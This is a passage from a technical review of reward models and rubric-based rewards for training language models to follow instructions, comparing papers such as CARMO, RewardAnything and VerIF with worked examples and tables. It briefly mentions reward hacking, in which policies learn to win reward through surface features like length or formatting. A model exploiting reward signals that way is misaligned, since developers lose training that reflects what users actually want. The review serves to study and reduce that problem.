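| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.720 | 0.771 | 0.858 |

Giving the context-aware model a guessed context raised its accuracy by less than one point, which is within the noise for 1,000 votes, and left it slightly less accurate than the model it was trained from. A model that follows the context more closely also follows a wrong guess more closely, so errors in the guessed context can cancel out its better predictions.

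The 0.909 is best read as a rough ceiling for a scorer with perfect knowledge of the user's reasons. No one could reach it in use, because it requires knowing in advance which response won. GPT-4 Turbo could present any feature that distinguished the winner as the criterion, whether or not the user cared about it. This is close to the extreme case in which the context names the preferred response.

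The same problem affects any method that has a model write the criteria, including CARMO, which is covered in the next section. It is less serious for system prompts, because the developer has stated at least the main rules. Pitis and colleagues ran two further tests that resemble this situation. They wrote one context for each category of comparison in two existing benchmarks. For example, the context for the dangerous requests category was about refusing such requests. The context-aware model's accuracy rose from 0.838 to 0.871 on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, and from 0.887 to 0.919 on a dataset about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A developer who knows the product could write such contexts, but in these tests the contexts also reveal the rule behind the labels.

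### What the experiments leave untested

Pitis and colleagues did not use their reward model to train a policy, and none of their tests measures whether a response meets a list of separate constraints. Their data are synthetic, mostly in English, and limited to single messages.

For the library, the most important gap is the lack of a test on constraint lists. Each RPR context states or implies one criterion. GPT-4 Turbo chose the criteria from 40 categories, which include tone, factual accuracy and humour but not exact lengths or forbidden words. Its instructions also excluded criteria as plain as "level of detail" or "simplicity". The Multifaceted system prompts combine several preferences, but the losing response was written for a different system prompt and often misses several of them, so a scorer can choose correctly by judging overall fit. A reward model could therefore do very well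 on RPR and still give almost the same score to responses B and C, which differ only in the closing question.

One could extend the approach to such cases by pairing B and C under two system prompts that differ only in that one requires a closing question and the other forbids it. A program can verify the labels for such constraints. The published results don't show how well a reward model would learn from these pairs, or how it would weigh four rules at once.

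### Pairs that can be ranked without reading the prompt

Reversal data work because a model that ignores the context is less accurate in training. With ordinary preference data, a model can often ignore the context without losing accuracy. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3.1 reward model with 8 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human preferences about conversations. They then deleted increasing amounts of the context, starting from the beginning, and measured how often the model still chose the better response. It was right 72.0% of the time with the full context, 71.9% with half of it deleted, 68.5% with 90% deleted, and 61.8% with 97% deleted.

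They conclude that the model has learned a shortcut and relies mainly on the response. The deletion test may have a milder explanation, because the latest request comes at the end of the context and usually survives until most of the text is gone. If the earlier messages were irrelevant to that request, even a perfect judge would lose little accuracy. Stronger evidence that the model neglects context comes from some hand-picked cases in which they edited the context to make a good response unsuitable and the reward stayed high (in one example, it was 2.87 before the edit and 2.95 after). Their analysis of the training data suggests a cause. Most of the information relevant to the response is near the end of the context, so the model gets little practice in using the beginning, where a system prompt would be.

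More training examples with criteria don't necessarily help if the criteria make no difference to the answer. Pitis and colleagues also trained Mistral RM on other datasets, including the Preference Collection, which gives a criterion with every pair of responses. But its test set, Preference Bench, can be judged with about 89% accuracy without the criteria.

| Training examples added to Mistral RM | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted system prompts |
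|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.867 | 0.749 | 0.679 |
| 40,000 from the Preference Collection | 0.908 | 0.798 | 0.641 |
| 40,000 from the Preference Collection, Multifaceted data and ordinary pairs | 0.931 | 0.861 | 0.847 |
| About 34,000 from RPR and ordinary pairs | 0.985 | 0.962 | 0.787 |

Training on the Preference Collection alone modestly improved scores on RPR but lowered accuracy on system prompts. Gains on RPR were larger when a third of the mixture was Multifaceted data, which also contain preference reversals. The highest score in each column comes from a model trained on the same kind of data it was tested on, so those scores aren't fair comparisons. The transfer between the RPR and Multifaceted data is more informative, and it suggests that models learn more from contrasts between contexts than from just being given a context.

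Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, argue that pairs whose ranking depends only weakly on the context actively teach a reward model to ignore it. Imagine a polite, correct reply beside a rude one full of errors. The polite reply wins under almost any system prompt, so the model can learn to recognise it from the response alone. Distribution-Aware Reward Modeling, or DARM, keeps the usual training objective and adds a term that favours a strong connection between the context and the reward. It uses conditional mutual information:

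$$I(X;R\mid Y)=H(R\mid Y)-H(R\mid X,Y)$$

Here $X$ is the context, $Y$ is the response, $R$ is the predicted reward, and $H$ measures uncertainty. The quantity measures how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the reward once the response is known. If Response B scores 0.8 under every system prompt, the quantity is zero. If B scores 0.9 for the children's library and 0.2 for the university, and both contexts are equally likely, it is one bit.

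A model that gave B 0.2 for the children and 0.9 for the university would also reach one bit. The added term makes the score sensitive to context, but the right direction has to come from the preference labels. If few labels depend on the context, a model might become sensitive to irrelevant details in it, as the assistants in PersistBench were. Liu and colleagues report that DARM gave more accurate and consistent scores than strong alternatives, on both familiar and new kinds of data, and that policies trained with it were better aligned.

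*RRM: Robust Reward Model Training Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2024) adds responses from other prompts to the training pairs, so that length or polish alone no longer predicts which response is preferred. This should teach a reward model to reject a polished answer to the wrong question. It probably helps less with an answer that breaks one rule, since that answer still looks relevant. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) splits the reward into a part that depends only on the response and a part that depends on the prompt and response together, which shows how much of a score is unrelated to the prompt.

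Dou and colleagues' method, AttnRM, uses a language model to mark the parts of the context that matter for judging the response. Training then favours attention to those parts and penalises concentrating attention on a few tokens. Dou and colleagues compared policies trained with the resulting reward model against policies trained with a standard one.

| Task | AttnRM policy wins | Ties | AttnRM policy loses |
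|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 36% | 44% | 20% |
| Helpfulness | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Summaries of forum posts | 62% | 9% | 29% |

The advantage is clearest for summaries, where nobody can judge the response without the original post. This is the best available evidence that a reward model that reads the context produces a better policy. But the tasks test general quality and contain no lists of constraints, so they don't show whether the policy would follow a system prompt more reliably.

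### Long contexts

In a long conversation, the scorer also has to find the relevant part of the context. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested two general language models and two specially trained ones as judges of response pairs, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Most did well with contexts under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, roughly 3,000 English words, all four were right less than half the time, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths. The judges with 70 billion parameters did hardly better than Qwen3-8B.

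Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on one kind of task at 128,000 tokens. Random judgement would be right half the time, so the model was almost certainly not just guessing, although Tang and colleagues describe the judges' performance as close to random. Many failures must have another cause, and one that the paper mentions is that judges often stopped using the required answer format when inputs were long. Judges also wrote explanations that contradicted their verdicts. In training, an unusable verdict is easier to handle than a wrong one, because a developer can discard it or ask again.

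Two standard methods for extending the length of text a judge can process improved a judge with 7 billion parameters somewhat on long contexts but made it much worse on short ones. Tang and colleagues instead created long training examples by identifying the passages needed to judge a response, having a strong model give its verdict on those passages alone, and then putting the irrelevant text back in. Fine-tuning on these examples, mixed with ordinary short ones, taught the judge to find the relevant passages and use the right format. Preference training then favoured verdicts that agreed with their explanations. Training a judge with 8 billion parameters took under 36 hours on eight GPUs.

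The table shows the results on their benchmark, Long-RewardBench. The first column is a plain average over the seven kinds of task in which the judge compares two responses. The second is the paper's overall score, which also includes tasks in which the judge ranks several responses.

| Judge | Pairs correct | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.9 | 31.3 |
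| Qwen3-8B after both stages | 61.3 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B Instruct | 64.5 | 42.7 |

Tang and colleagues report that the trained 8B model matches Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini was only a few points above random choice. Qwen2.5-72B was still better at comparing pairs. The labels also limit what these scores mean, because they came from automatic measures. For summaries, the response that overlapped more with a reference text was labeled better, which isn't always the one a careful reader would prefer. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may handle long inputs better.

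The contexts in Long-RewardBench are mostly material that a response should draw on, such as documents, code or worked examples. A judge that can find a fact in a document may still miss a standing rule from 40 messages ago. The benchmark's method of building examples should also work for standing rules. A developer could take a short conversation with a known verdict and insert unrelated messages between the system prompt and the final request. The verdict would still hold as long as none of the inserted messages changed the rules.

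## Writing the scoring criteria for each prompt

A scorer can also account for context without special training. A language model writes a list of criteria for each prompt, then the same model or another scores each response against the list. *IF-RewardBench* gave its judges ready-made checklists, but a training run has thousands of prompts, and few developers can afford to have people write a checklist for each.

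Some criteria can be copied straight from the prompt. The library's system prompt states four rules, so a model can list them, and anyone can check the list against the prompt for missing or distorted rules. Other criteria have to be inferred. A model can safely infer that the reply should explain correctly how to renew a card. It might also infer that the reply should cover every step in full detail, which works against the 80-word limit even though it sounds just as reasonable for a how-to question. Inferred criteria are also harder to check, because the only standard for them is what the library or the visitor wants. When Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo guess the criterion behind people's votes, the guesses improved their context-aware model's accuracy by less than one point.

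### CARMO

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, want to stop reward models from rewarding surface features. In their example, a student asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe. A model that has learned that lists score well returns a shallow outline instead of an argument. CARMO has a strong language model write criteria for that particular request, such as logical flow or depth of explanation. A judge then gives the response a score $s_j$ on each criterion, and the total is

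$$S=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\beta_j s_j$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$.

The model that writes the criteria may also see a reference answer or the responses. Seeing the responses can help it find criteria on which they differ, but it may also write criteria that suit the response it already prefers. In the two-stage version, the model first writes the criteria from the instruction, and the judge then applies them to every response. A single call that writes criteria and judges at once may apply different criteria to two responses to the same prompt. With GPT-4o, the two-stage version scored higher than the single call on almost every part of RewardBench.

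Gupta and colleagues compare CARMO with two simpler ways of prompting the same judge. In one, the judge gives only a verdict, and in the other, it receives the same general criteria for every prompt, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The table shows the percentage of RewardBench comparisons each method got right, as an unweighted average over the four categories and for difficult chat requests alone.

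| Judge | Bare verdict, average | Fixed criteria, average | CARMO, average | Fixed criteria, difficult chat | CARMO, difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 90.7 | 92.2 | 80.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 87.8 | 67.7 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.9 | 84.6 | 90.3 | 65.6 | 85.7 |

The paper describes CARMO as consistently better than fixed criteria, but it made no difference on average for GPT-4. GPT-4o and Llama each gained less than two points. GPT-4o mini gained almost six, nearly all of it from a 20-point jump on difficult chat that put it ahead of GPT-4o. That jump is odd enough that the experiment should be repeated.

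Gupta and colleagues also used CARMO to produce training data. They rescored the responses in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They then trained two small models on the new labels using DPO and SWEPO, a related method that learns from several scored responses at once. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares each response with one from a reference model. The length-controlled rate corrects for judges' preference for longer responses.

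| Policy and method | Length-controlled, original labels | Length-controlled, CARMO labels | Raw, original labels | Raw, CARMO labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 16.6 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 16.3 |
| Mistral 7B, SWEPO | 20.3 | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 16.9 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, SWEPO | 18.9 | 22.2 | 15.3 | 19.5 |

The 22.5% in the paper's abstract is one of these win rates, so the improvement is about two points. In every row the raw rate rose more than the length-controlled one, which suggests that the CARMO labels also made the policies write longer responses. That is awkward for a method designed to avoid rewarding surface features. If a different judge model wrote the original labels, the comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria. AlpacaEval doesn't test whether a response meets a list of constraints.

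Calling a large model twice for every response is expensive, so Gupta and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate the large one, a process called distillation. GPT-4 wrote criteria, feedback and scores for an existing dataset. One Llama 2 model then learned to write the criteria and another learned to judge by them. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the 13-billion-parameter version averaged 83.8% and the 7-billion-parameter version 81.1%. Both beat Llama 2 models of the same size trained as Prometheus judges, which need someone to supply the rubric. GPT-4 with CARMO reached 89.9%. The small model that writes criteria learned from examples that included a reference answer, so it may do worse on open-ended prompts that have none.

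### What the two theorems prove

Gupta and colleagues support CARMO with two theorems about predicting the true reward $R$, a number for the real quality of each response, from a weighted sum of criteria. If the criteria are uncorrelated with one another and $\rho_j$ is the correlation of criterion $j$ with $R$, the best possible weights leave a mean squared error of

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)\Big(1-\sum_j \rho_j^2\Big)$$

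The first theorem states that a list of only relevant criteria always has lower error than a list of the same length that includes some spurious ones. Relevant criteria have at least some minimum correlation with $R$, while spurious criteria have a correlation close to zero. The paper identifies the list of relevant criteria with CARMO, but this assumes that CARMO generates only relevant criteria, which is what needs to be shown.

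The theorem is also false as stated. Let $R$ have variance 1, and let the mixed list contain one criterion that has correlation 0.9 with $R$ and a spurious one that has correlation 0. Its error is $1-0.81=0.19$. A list of two relevant criteria, each with correlation 0.3, has an error of $1-0.09-0.09=0.82$. The theorem does hold if the relevant list keeps every useful criterion from the mixed list and replaces the spurious ones with criteria that add information, but then it amounts to little more than the claim that extra information helps.

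It also leaves out the main danger of a spurious criterion, which is that the criterion may count heavily in the score. The best weights would give such a criterion a weight of zero, so it would only take up space on the list. In practice, nobody can fit the weights to the true reward, because the true reward is unknown.

The second theorem is that, for any finite list of criteria, some reward exists that no weighted sum of them predicts better than a constant guess. Suppose the list covers only length and bullet points, while the user cares only about whether the reply has a closing question. If closing questions are equally common in every combination of long or short and bulleted or plain replies, no choice of weights improves on a constant guess. The general proof treats criteria and rewards as vectors. A list of $n$ criteria spans at most $n$ dimensions, and the space of possible rewards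 has more, so some reward is at right angles to all of them.

Gupta and colleagues take this as a reason to generate new criteria for each prompt, but the theorem applies to generated criteria too. Suppose a generator writes up to $n$ criteria and always gives the same list for the same prompt. Let $d_j(x,y)$ be the score of response $y$ on the $j$-th criterion generated for prompt $x$. Although the wording changes from prompt to prompt, $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are still $n$ fixed functions of the prompt and the response, so there is still some reward they can't handle. Gupta and colleagues only informally conjecture that adaptive criteria succeed. They also present the theorems as explaining how other methods can fail, not as refuting their performance in practice. A useful generator only has to handle the rewards that developers and users actually have, rather than every conceivable reward, and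 we can't determine whether it does so by mathematics alone.

### An omitted, an invented and a misweighted criterion

A good list of criteria for the library prompt has five items: the four rules in the system prompt and a correct explanation of how to renew a card. Suppose the library considers all five equally important, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. Response A, the long bulleted list, meets two criteria: the correct explanation and the closing question. Response B meets all five, and Response C meets all but the closing question. The table shows what happens when the list of criteria is faulty.

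| List of criteria | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, equal weights | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Closing question omitted | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Covers every step in full detail" invented | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Closing question given a weight of 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Invented criterion given a weight of 5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If the list omits the closing question, B and C tie. The invented criterion doesn't change the order of the three responses, but it weakens the length limit. A 95-word version of B that covers every step in detail would break the limit but meet the invented criterion, so it would also score 0.83, and the policy would gain nothing by staying under 80 words.

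Giving the closing question too much weight puts A ahead of C, although A breaks three rules and C only one. B stays on top under any set of positive weights because it meets every criterion. If the criteria are correct, wrong weights therefore affect only the order of imperfect responses. That order still matters in training, because a policy that is learning to follow a difficult prompt may produce only imperfect responses.

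The last row combines two faults. The invented criterion counts for more than three of the real ones together, so A beats B, and training favours the long bulleted list that the library ruled out.

### Three scores from one prompt

A second source of criteria can compensate for some of these faults. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) combine three scores in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. GPT-5 reads the prompt and writes a weighted rubric. Separately, a smaller model extracts the rules that a program can check and writes the programs. Both steps happen before the policy responds, so the criteria can't be written to favour a particular response, and every response to a prompt is scored on the same criteria.

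A judge marks each rubric item as met, partly met or not met, which counts as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the weighted average is the rubric score $s_r$. The share of programs that the response passes is $s_c$. The judge also gives an overall mark out of ten without looking at the rubric, and a tenth of that mark is $s_g$. The reward is

$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the influence of the overall mark and equals 1 in the ranking tests. If the prompt has no rule that a program can check, $s_c$ drops out and the denominator becomes $1+\alpha$.

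For the library, programs could check the length, the list and the closing question. Suppose the rubric omits the closing question, so that B and C both have a rubric score of 1, and both get an overall mark of 8. B passes all three programs and C passes two. Their rewards are 0.93 and 0.82, so B is ahead again. If the rubric had omitted the reading level instead, only the overall mark could have made up for it. The programs can also have faults. Weng and colleagues run each one once to check that it works, which would catch a program that crashes but not one that allows 800 words instead of 80.

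They tested the combinations on the instruction-following subset of *RewardBench 2*, where guessing scores 25%. In the table, the stronger judge is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the weaker is Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Scores used | Stronger judge | Weaker judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 54.4 | 41.7 |
| Overall mark | 61.8 | 34.4 |
| Rubric and programs | 59.6 | 51.8 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 68.3 | 44.2 |
| All three | 71.0 | 53.8 |

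With the stronger judge, the rubric alone did worse than a simple overall mark, possibly because the rubric spreads its weight over many qualities, while only one constraint separates the right response from the others. Errors in judging individual items could have the same effect. The weaker judge did better with the rubric, which fits *IF-RewardBench*'s finding that checklists helped weaker judges most. Combining all three scores worked best for both judges. The subset has only 160 requests, so gaps of two or three points mean little.

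### Evidence on faulty criteria

Weng and colleagues also used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B instead of GPT-5 to write the rubrics and changed nothing else. On the same subset, the rubric-only score fell from 54.4% to 51.3%, and the combined score from 71.0% to 68.9%. Over the whole benchmark, the rubric-only score fell from 77.0 to 75.0 and the combined score only from 85.1 to 84.5, so the other two scores seem to compensate for part of the difference. The test may put Qwen at a disadvantage, because the researchers had developed their instructions around GPT-5. It also measures only the difference between the two models, so it can't reveal a rule that both omit.

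Another test used 100 prompts with 16 responses each, chosen so that the responses differed in how many checkable rules they followed. The reward ranked a response that followed fewer of these rules above one that followed more in 14.8% of cases without the programs and 3.1% with them. Some of that drop was guaranteed, because the same programs were also used to count how many rules each response followed. The 14.8% figure doesn't have this problem, but it may have several causes. The rubric may have omitted a rule or given it too little weight, the judge may have misread the response, or the response may have been better in other ways.

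These figures measure the damage to rankings, not how often a model omits, invents or misweights a criterion. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a related problem: CARMO may write different criteria for the same prompt on different runs. A developer could use this variation as a simple check by generating several lists of criteria and scoring the same responses with each. If two lists rank a pair of responses in opposite orders, at least one ranking must be wrong. Agreement between the lists would be weaker evidence, since they could all share the same fault.

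### Principles that a developer supplies

A developer who knows what a product needs can also write the criteria directly. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that takes a plain-language principle as part of its input. They object to letting a model choose the principle, because people with different priorities can reasonably rank the same responses differently.

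They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 of them for training. The model, based on Qwen3-8B, reads a principle, a prompt and a group of responses, then reasons about them before scoring and ranking the whole group. They trained it with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 examples. The penalty for ranking two responses in the wrong order was larger when the responses differed more in quality.

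The other 50 principles went into a benchmark, RABench. Ten language models wrote responses that tried to follow a given principle, and four strong models ranked them. An algorithm kept the parts of the rankings on which most of the four agreed, and two people then checked each result. The 1,002 rankings that both accepted contain 31,806 pairs of responses.

| Scorer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
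| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% |
| FsfairX, a standard reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, a standard reward model | 63.0% |

RewardAnything matches GPT-4.1 with only 8 billion parameters, which is impressive, but both models had an advantage. GPT-4.1 was one of the four models whose rankings became the labels, and RewardAnything was trained on labels made in much the same way. A scorer can also rank 67.4% of the pairs correctly without knowing the principle, presumably because some responses are simply better. RABench is therefore a weaker test of whether a model uses the criteria than Pitis and colleagues' reversal data, where a scorer that ignores the context gets only half right.

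A stated principle can also correct a reward model's known bias toward long, well-formatted answers. RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, includes a hard part in which the wrong answer is longer and better formatted than the right one. With a principle that put accuracy before length and style, RewardAnything scored 84.4% there, compared with 74.4% for Qwen3-8B before training. Yu and colleagues also tried different principles and found that those with clear priorities and structured rules generally worked best. This suggests that, instead of using numerical weights, the library could write "stay under 80 words even if this means leaving out detail", which settles the conflict that the invented criterion created. But most principles in RABench describe one general preference, so the scores don't show how well the model would apply four separate rules at once.

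### Inferring the prompt from the response

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) describes FLIP, a method that uses no scoring criteria. A small language model receives only the response and predicts the instruction that produced it. The reward is the word overlap between the predicted and real instructions, measured by F1. If there is a system prompt, the model receives the response and the user's request and predicts the system prompt instead. The idea is that a reader should be able to reconstruct an instruction from a response that follows it closely.

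Wang and colleagues tested 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters on four subsets of *RewardBench 2*. FLIP chose the best of four responses 34.5% of the time on average, while the same models used as ordinary judges did so 17.3% to 21.0% of the time, depending on the method. The paper reports this as a relative improvement of 79.6%. The judges did worse than the 25% expected from guessing, possibly because of ties or unusable verdicts. FLIP did best at spotting off-topic responses, with 59.6%.

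It scored 23.3% on the subset for precise constraints, no better than guessing. Word overlap is a poor measure of whether a response follows a rule. If the library's prompt includes "Reply in under 80 words", a model might infer "Reply in under 150 words" from the 140-word Response A. Four of the five words match, for an F1 of 0.8. For Response B it might infer "Keep the answer short", which shares no words with the rule and scores zero, although B followed the rule and A did not. Prohibitions are even harder to infer, since a reply without bullet points gives little sign that the prompt banned them.

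FLIP still did fairly well as a training signal. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with Qwen3-1.7B as the scorer, and its IFEval score rose from 75.4% to 81.3%, compared with 78.0% when the same model was used as an ordinary judge. With the larger Qwen3-4B, FLIP raised the score to only 78.6%, so part of the difference may be noise. On the harder constraints of IFBench, the policy improved from 18.8% to at most 20.5%.

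## Training a model on constraint-level rewards

Criteria, judges and programs affect a policy only once a training algorithm turns their verdicts into rewards. When a prompt has several constraints, the developer also has to decide how to combine the verdicts into one number, and this choice determines which partial successes the policy learns from.

### One training step

Most of the methods in this section use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a version of the reinforcement learning described in the first section. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, often between 5 and 16, and a scorer combines its verdicts on the constraints in each response into a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response, which Zhong, Yao and He (2026), in *ContextIF*, write as

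$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Responses with above-average rewards have a positive advantage and become more probable, while those with below-average rewards become less probable. The algorithm also limits the size of each change and penalises the policy for moving far from the initial model.

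Training on these rewards can only reinforce responses that the policy already writes occasionally. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, looked for such responses by giving two models up to 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt. The success rate was over 20% higher than with one attempt, so the models could often write a compliant response even when a single attempt failed.

### The mean, all-or-nothing and a mixture

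The two simplest rewards are the two pass rates from the first section, applied to a single response. The mean is the share of constraints the response meets, and the all-or-nothing reward is 1 if it meets them all and 0 otherwise. Peng and colleagues average two all-or-nothing scores, one for the constraints checked by programs and one for those that need a judge.

The table shows the result of applying these rules to the library responses. A is the long bulleted list, B follows all four rules, and C lacks only the closing question. For the mixture, programs check everything except the reading level. The advantages are calculated by treating the three responses as one group.

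| Reward | A | B | C | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | −1.34 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.71 | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Programs and judge | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.22 | 1.22 | 0 |

With the mean as the reward, C becomes slightly more probable even though it breaks a rule, because A lowers the group's average. If the group contained only B and C, C would score below the average and become less probable. The all-or-nothing reward discourages C as much as A, so the policy learns nothing from the three rules that C follows.

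That is a serious drawback when full success is rare. In Vasileva's CSE tests, models passed 5.7% of tasks with eight constraints. If a policy had that success rate and its samples were independent, the chance of at least one full success in a group of eight would be

$$1-(1-0.057)^8 \approx 0.37$$

In the other 63% of groups, every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the step has no effect. The real share of such groups would probably be larger, because repeated attempts tend to fail on the same tasks. When one of the eight responses succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, including any that missed only one constraint.

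The mean gives a signal in far more groups, but it can favour the wrong policy. Suppose one policy follows exactly three of the library's four rules in every reply, while another follows all four in 60% of its replies and only one in the rest. Their average rewards are 0.75 and 0.70, so training on the mean favours the policy that never fully complies. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the averages are 0 and 0.60. The mean also gives every rule equal weight. If adding the closing question would push a reply over 80 words, the policy loses the same amount of reward whether it drops the question or exceeds the limit. A developer who cares more about one rule has to give it a larger weight.

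Neither rule protects the policy from the judge's errors. If eight responses comply equally well and the judge wrongly flags one constraint in one of them, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 under either rule. The mean lowers its reward only slightly, but dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the advantage just as large as under the other rule.

### Four sources of verdicts

In the AdvancedIF paper, He and colleagues describe a training method called Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL). People can't write a rubric for every training prompt, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on thousands of expert rubrics to write them. This raised the F1 score for the match between its criteria and the experts' from 0.639 to 0.790. They also trained a second copy of Maverick to check responses, first by having it imitate human verdicts and explanations on about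 5,000 prompts, then by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more. The reward was the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. Its F1 score for agreement with people rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second, about level with o3-mini.

Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions are all you need*, train a checker without any human verdicts. They start with an instruction that has up to five constraints and add the constraints one at a time. The policy writes a response $o_k$ to the version with the first $k$ constraints. Since $o_k$ was a response to constraint $c_k$ and $o_{k-1}$ was not, the checker learns to label $o_k$ as satisfying $c_k$ and $o_{k-1}$ as violating it. It does so by minimising

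$$L=-\sum_{k}\Big[\log f(o_k,c_k)+\log\big(1-f(o_{k-1},c_k)\big)\Big]$$

where $f(o,c)$ is the checker's estimate of the probability that response $o$ satisfies constraint $c$.

This shares a useful property with Pitis and colleagues' reversal data. The same response $o_1$ is a positive example for $c_1$ and a negative one for $c_2$, so a checker that ignores the constraint can't predict the labels. Some labels must be wrong. For example, a reply written before the library's closing-question rule was added may still satisfy it, because chat assistants often end with a question without being asked. But human rankings of 50 groups of responses closely matched the order the labels imply (a Kendall correlation of 0.94), and replacing the labels with human ones raised the checker's accuracy only from 85.3% to 86.1%. The more important limit is that the checker sees only the response and one constraint,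 so it can judge whether a reply is persuasive but not whether it avoids repeating advice from an earlier message.

Ren and colleagues score constraints such as style with the checker and the rest with programs, then average the scores. They also train the policy on the intermediate versions of each instruction, with one constraint, two constraints and so on, so that training includes easy cases as well as hard ones. Without those versions, the trained model scored 4.0 points lower on IFEval and 3.6 lower on FollowBench. The method needs constraints, which GPT-4o wrote, but no labels.

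For *VerIF*, Peng and colleagues built about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. They had a language model describe constraints that existing responses satisfied, so the constraints on a prompt rarely contradict one another. Programs check length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, judges in one pass whether the response satisfies all the other constraints. On a test of picking the better of two responses, programs and QwQ together were right 58.1% of the time, programs alone 48.6% and QwQ alone 37.4%. Scores can fall below 50% because rating both responses equally earns no credit.

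*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that writes a weighted checklist for each prompt, as CARMO does. Four small Qwen models answer the prompt with varying quality, and Qwen2.5-72B then lists the ways a response could fail. The same large model scores each response from 0 to 100 on each item 25 times, and the method averages those scores, along with the result of a program where one applies. The policy writes a pair of responses to each prompt rather than a group, and DPO trains it to prefer the one with the higher weighted average. The method keeps only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on some checklist item.

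Copying the checklist straight from the prompt worked less well than listing possible failures. The model trained with copied checklists scored 72.8% on FollowBench, compared with 75.3% for the other method, and 69.5% on IFEval's strict task-level rate, compared with 72.6%. The two methods scored the same on InFoBench.

### Conflicting results on how to combine verdicts

He et al. compared the rewards directly, and training on the all-or-nothing reward raised Maverick's average on AdvancedIF the most, from 51.4% to 58.1%. Training on the mean raised it to 53.6%. They report 55.7% for an equal mixture of the two, but its three published category scores average 52.8%, so at least one of those numbers is wrong.

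Ren and colleagues found the opposite when they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, with different scorers. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the trained model met every constraint. CFBench is a set of 1,000 prompts based on real-life uses.

| Scorer used in training | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
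| QwQ-32B, mean over constraints | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |
| QwQ-32B, all-or-nothing | 69.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| Ren and colleagues' checker | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size | 65.6 | 40.0 | 39.4 |

With the same judge, the mean reward beat the all-or-nothing reward by 1 to 5 points. Judging accuracy explains little of this gap, because QwQ's rankings matched human rankings almost equally well with either reward (Kendall correlations of 0.78 for the mean and 0.77 for all-or-nothing, with four constraints).

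He and colleagues suggest that the mean did worse in their experiment because their checker makes mistakes on individual criteria. This is unconvincing because the all-or-nothing reward depends on the same verdicts, and one mistaken "no" turns a reward of 1 into 0. Two other explanations seem more likely. AdvancedIF scores responses by the all-or-nothing rule, so that reward trains for what the benchmark measures. Maverick also passed about half of the benchmark's prompts before training. If the training prompts were similar, almost every group of responses would contain both successes and failures, and rare success would not be a problem. Ren and colleagues trained weaker models in groups of only five, where rare success matters more.

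No experiment has varied the starting success rate with everything else fixed, so this remains a guess. If it is right, a developer should use the mean while full successes are rare and switch to the all-or-nothing reward once they become common, which none of these studies tried.

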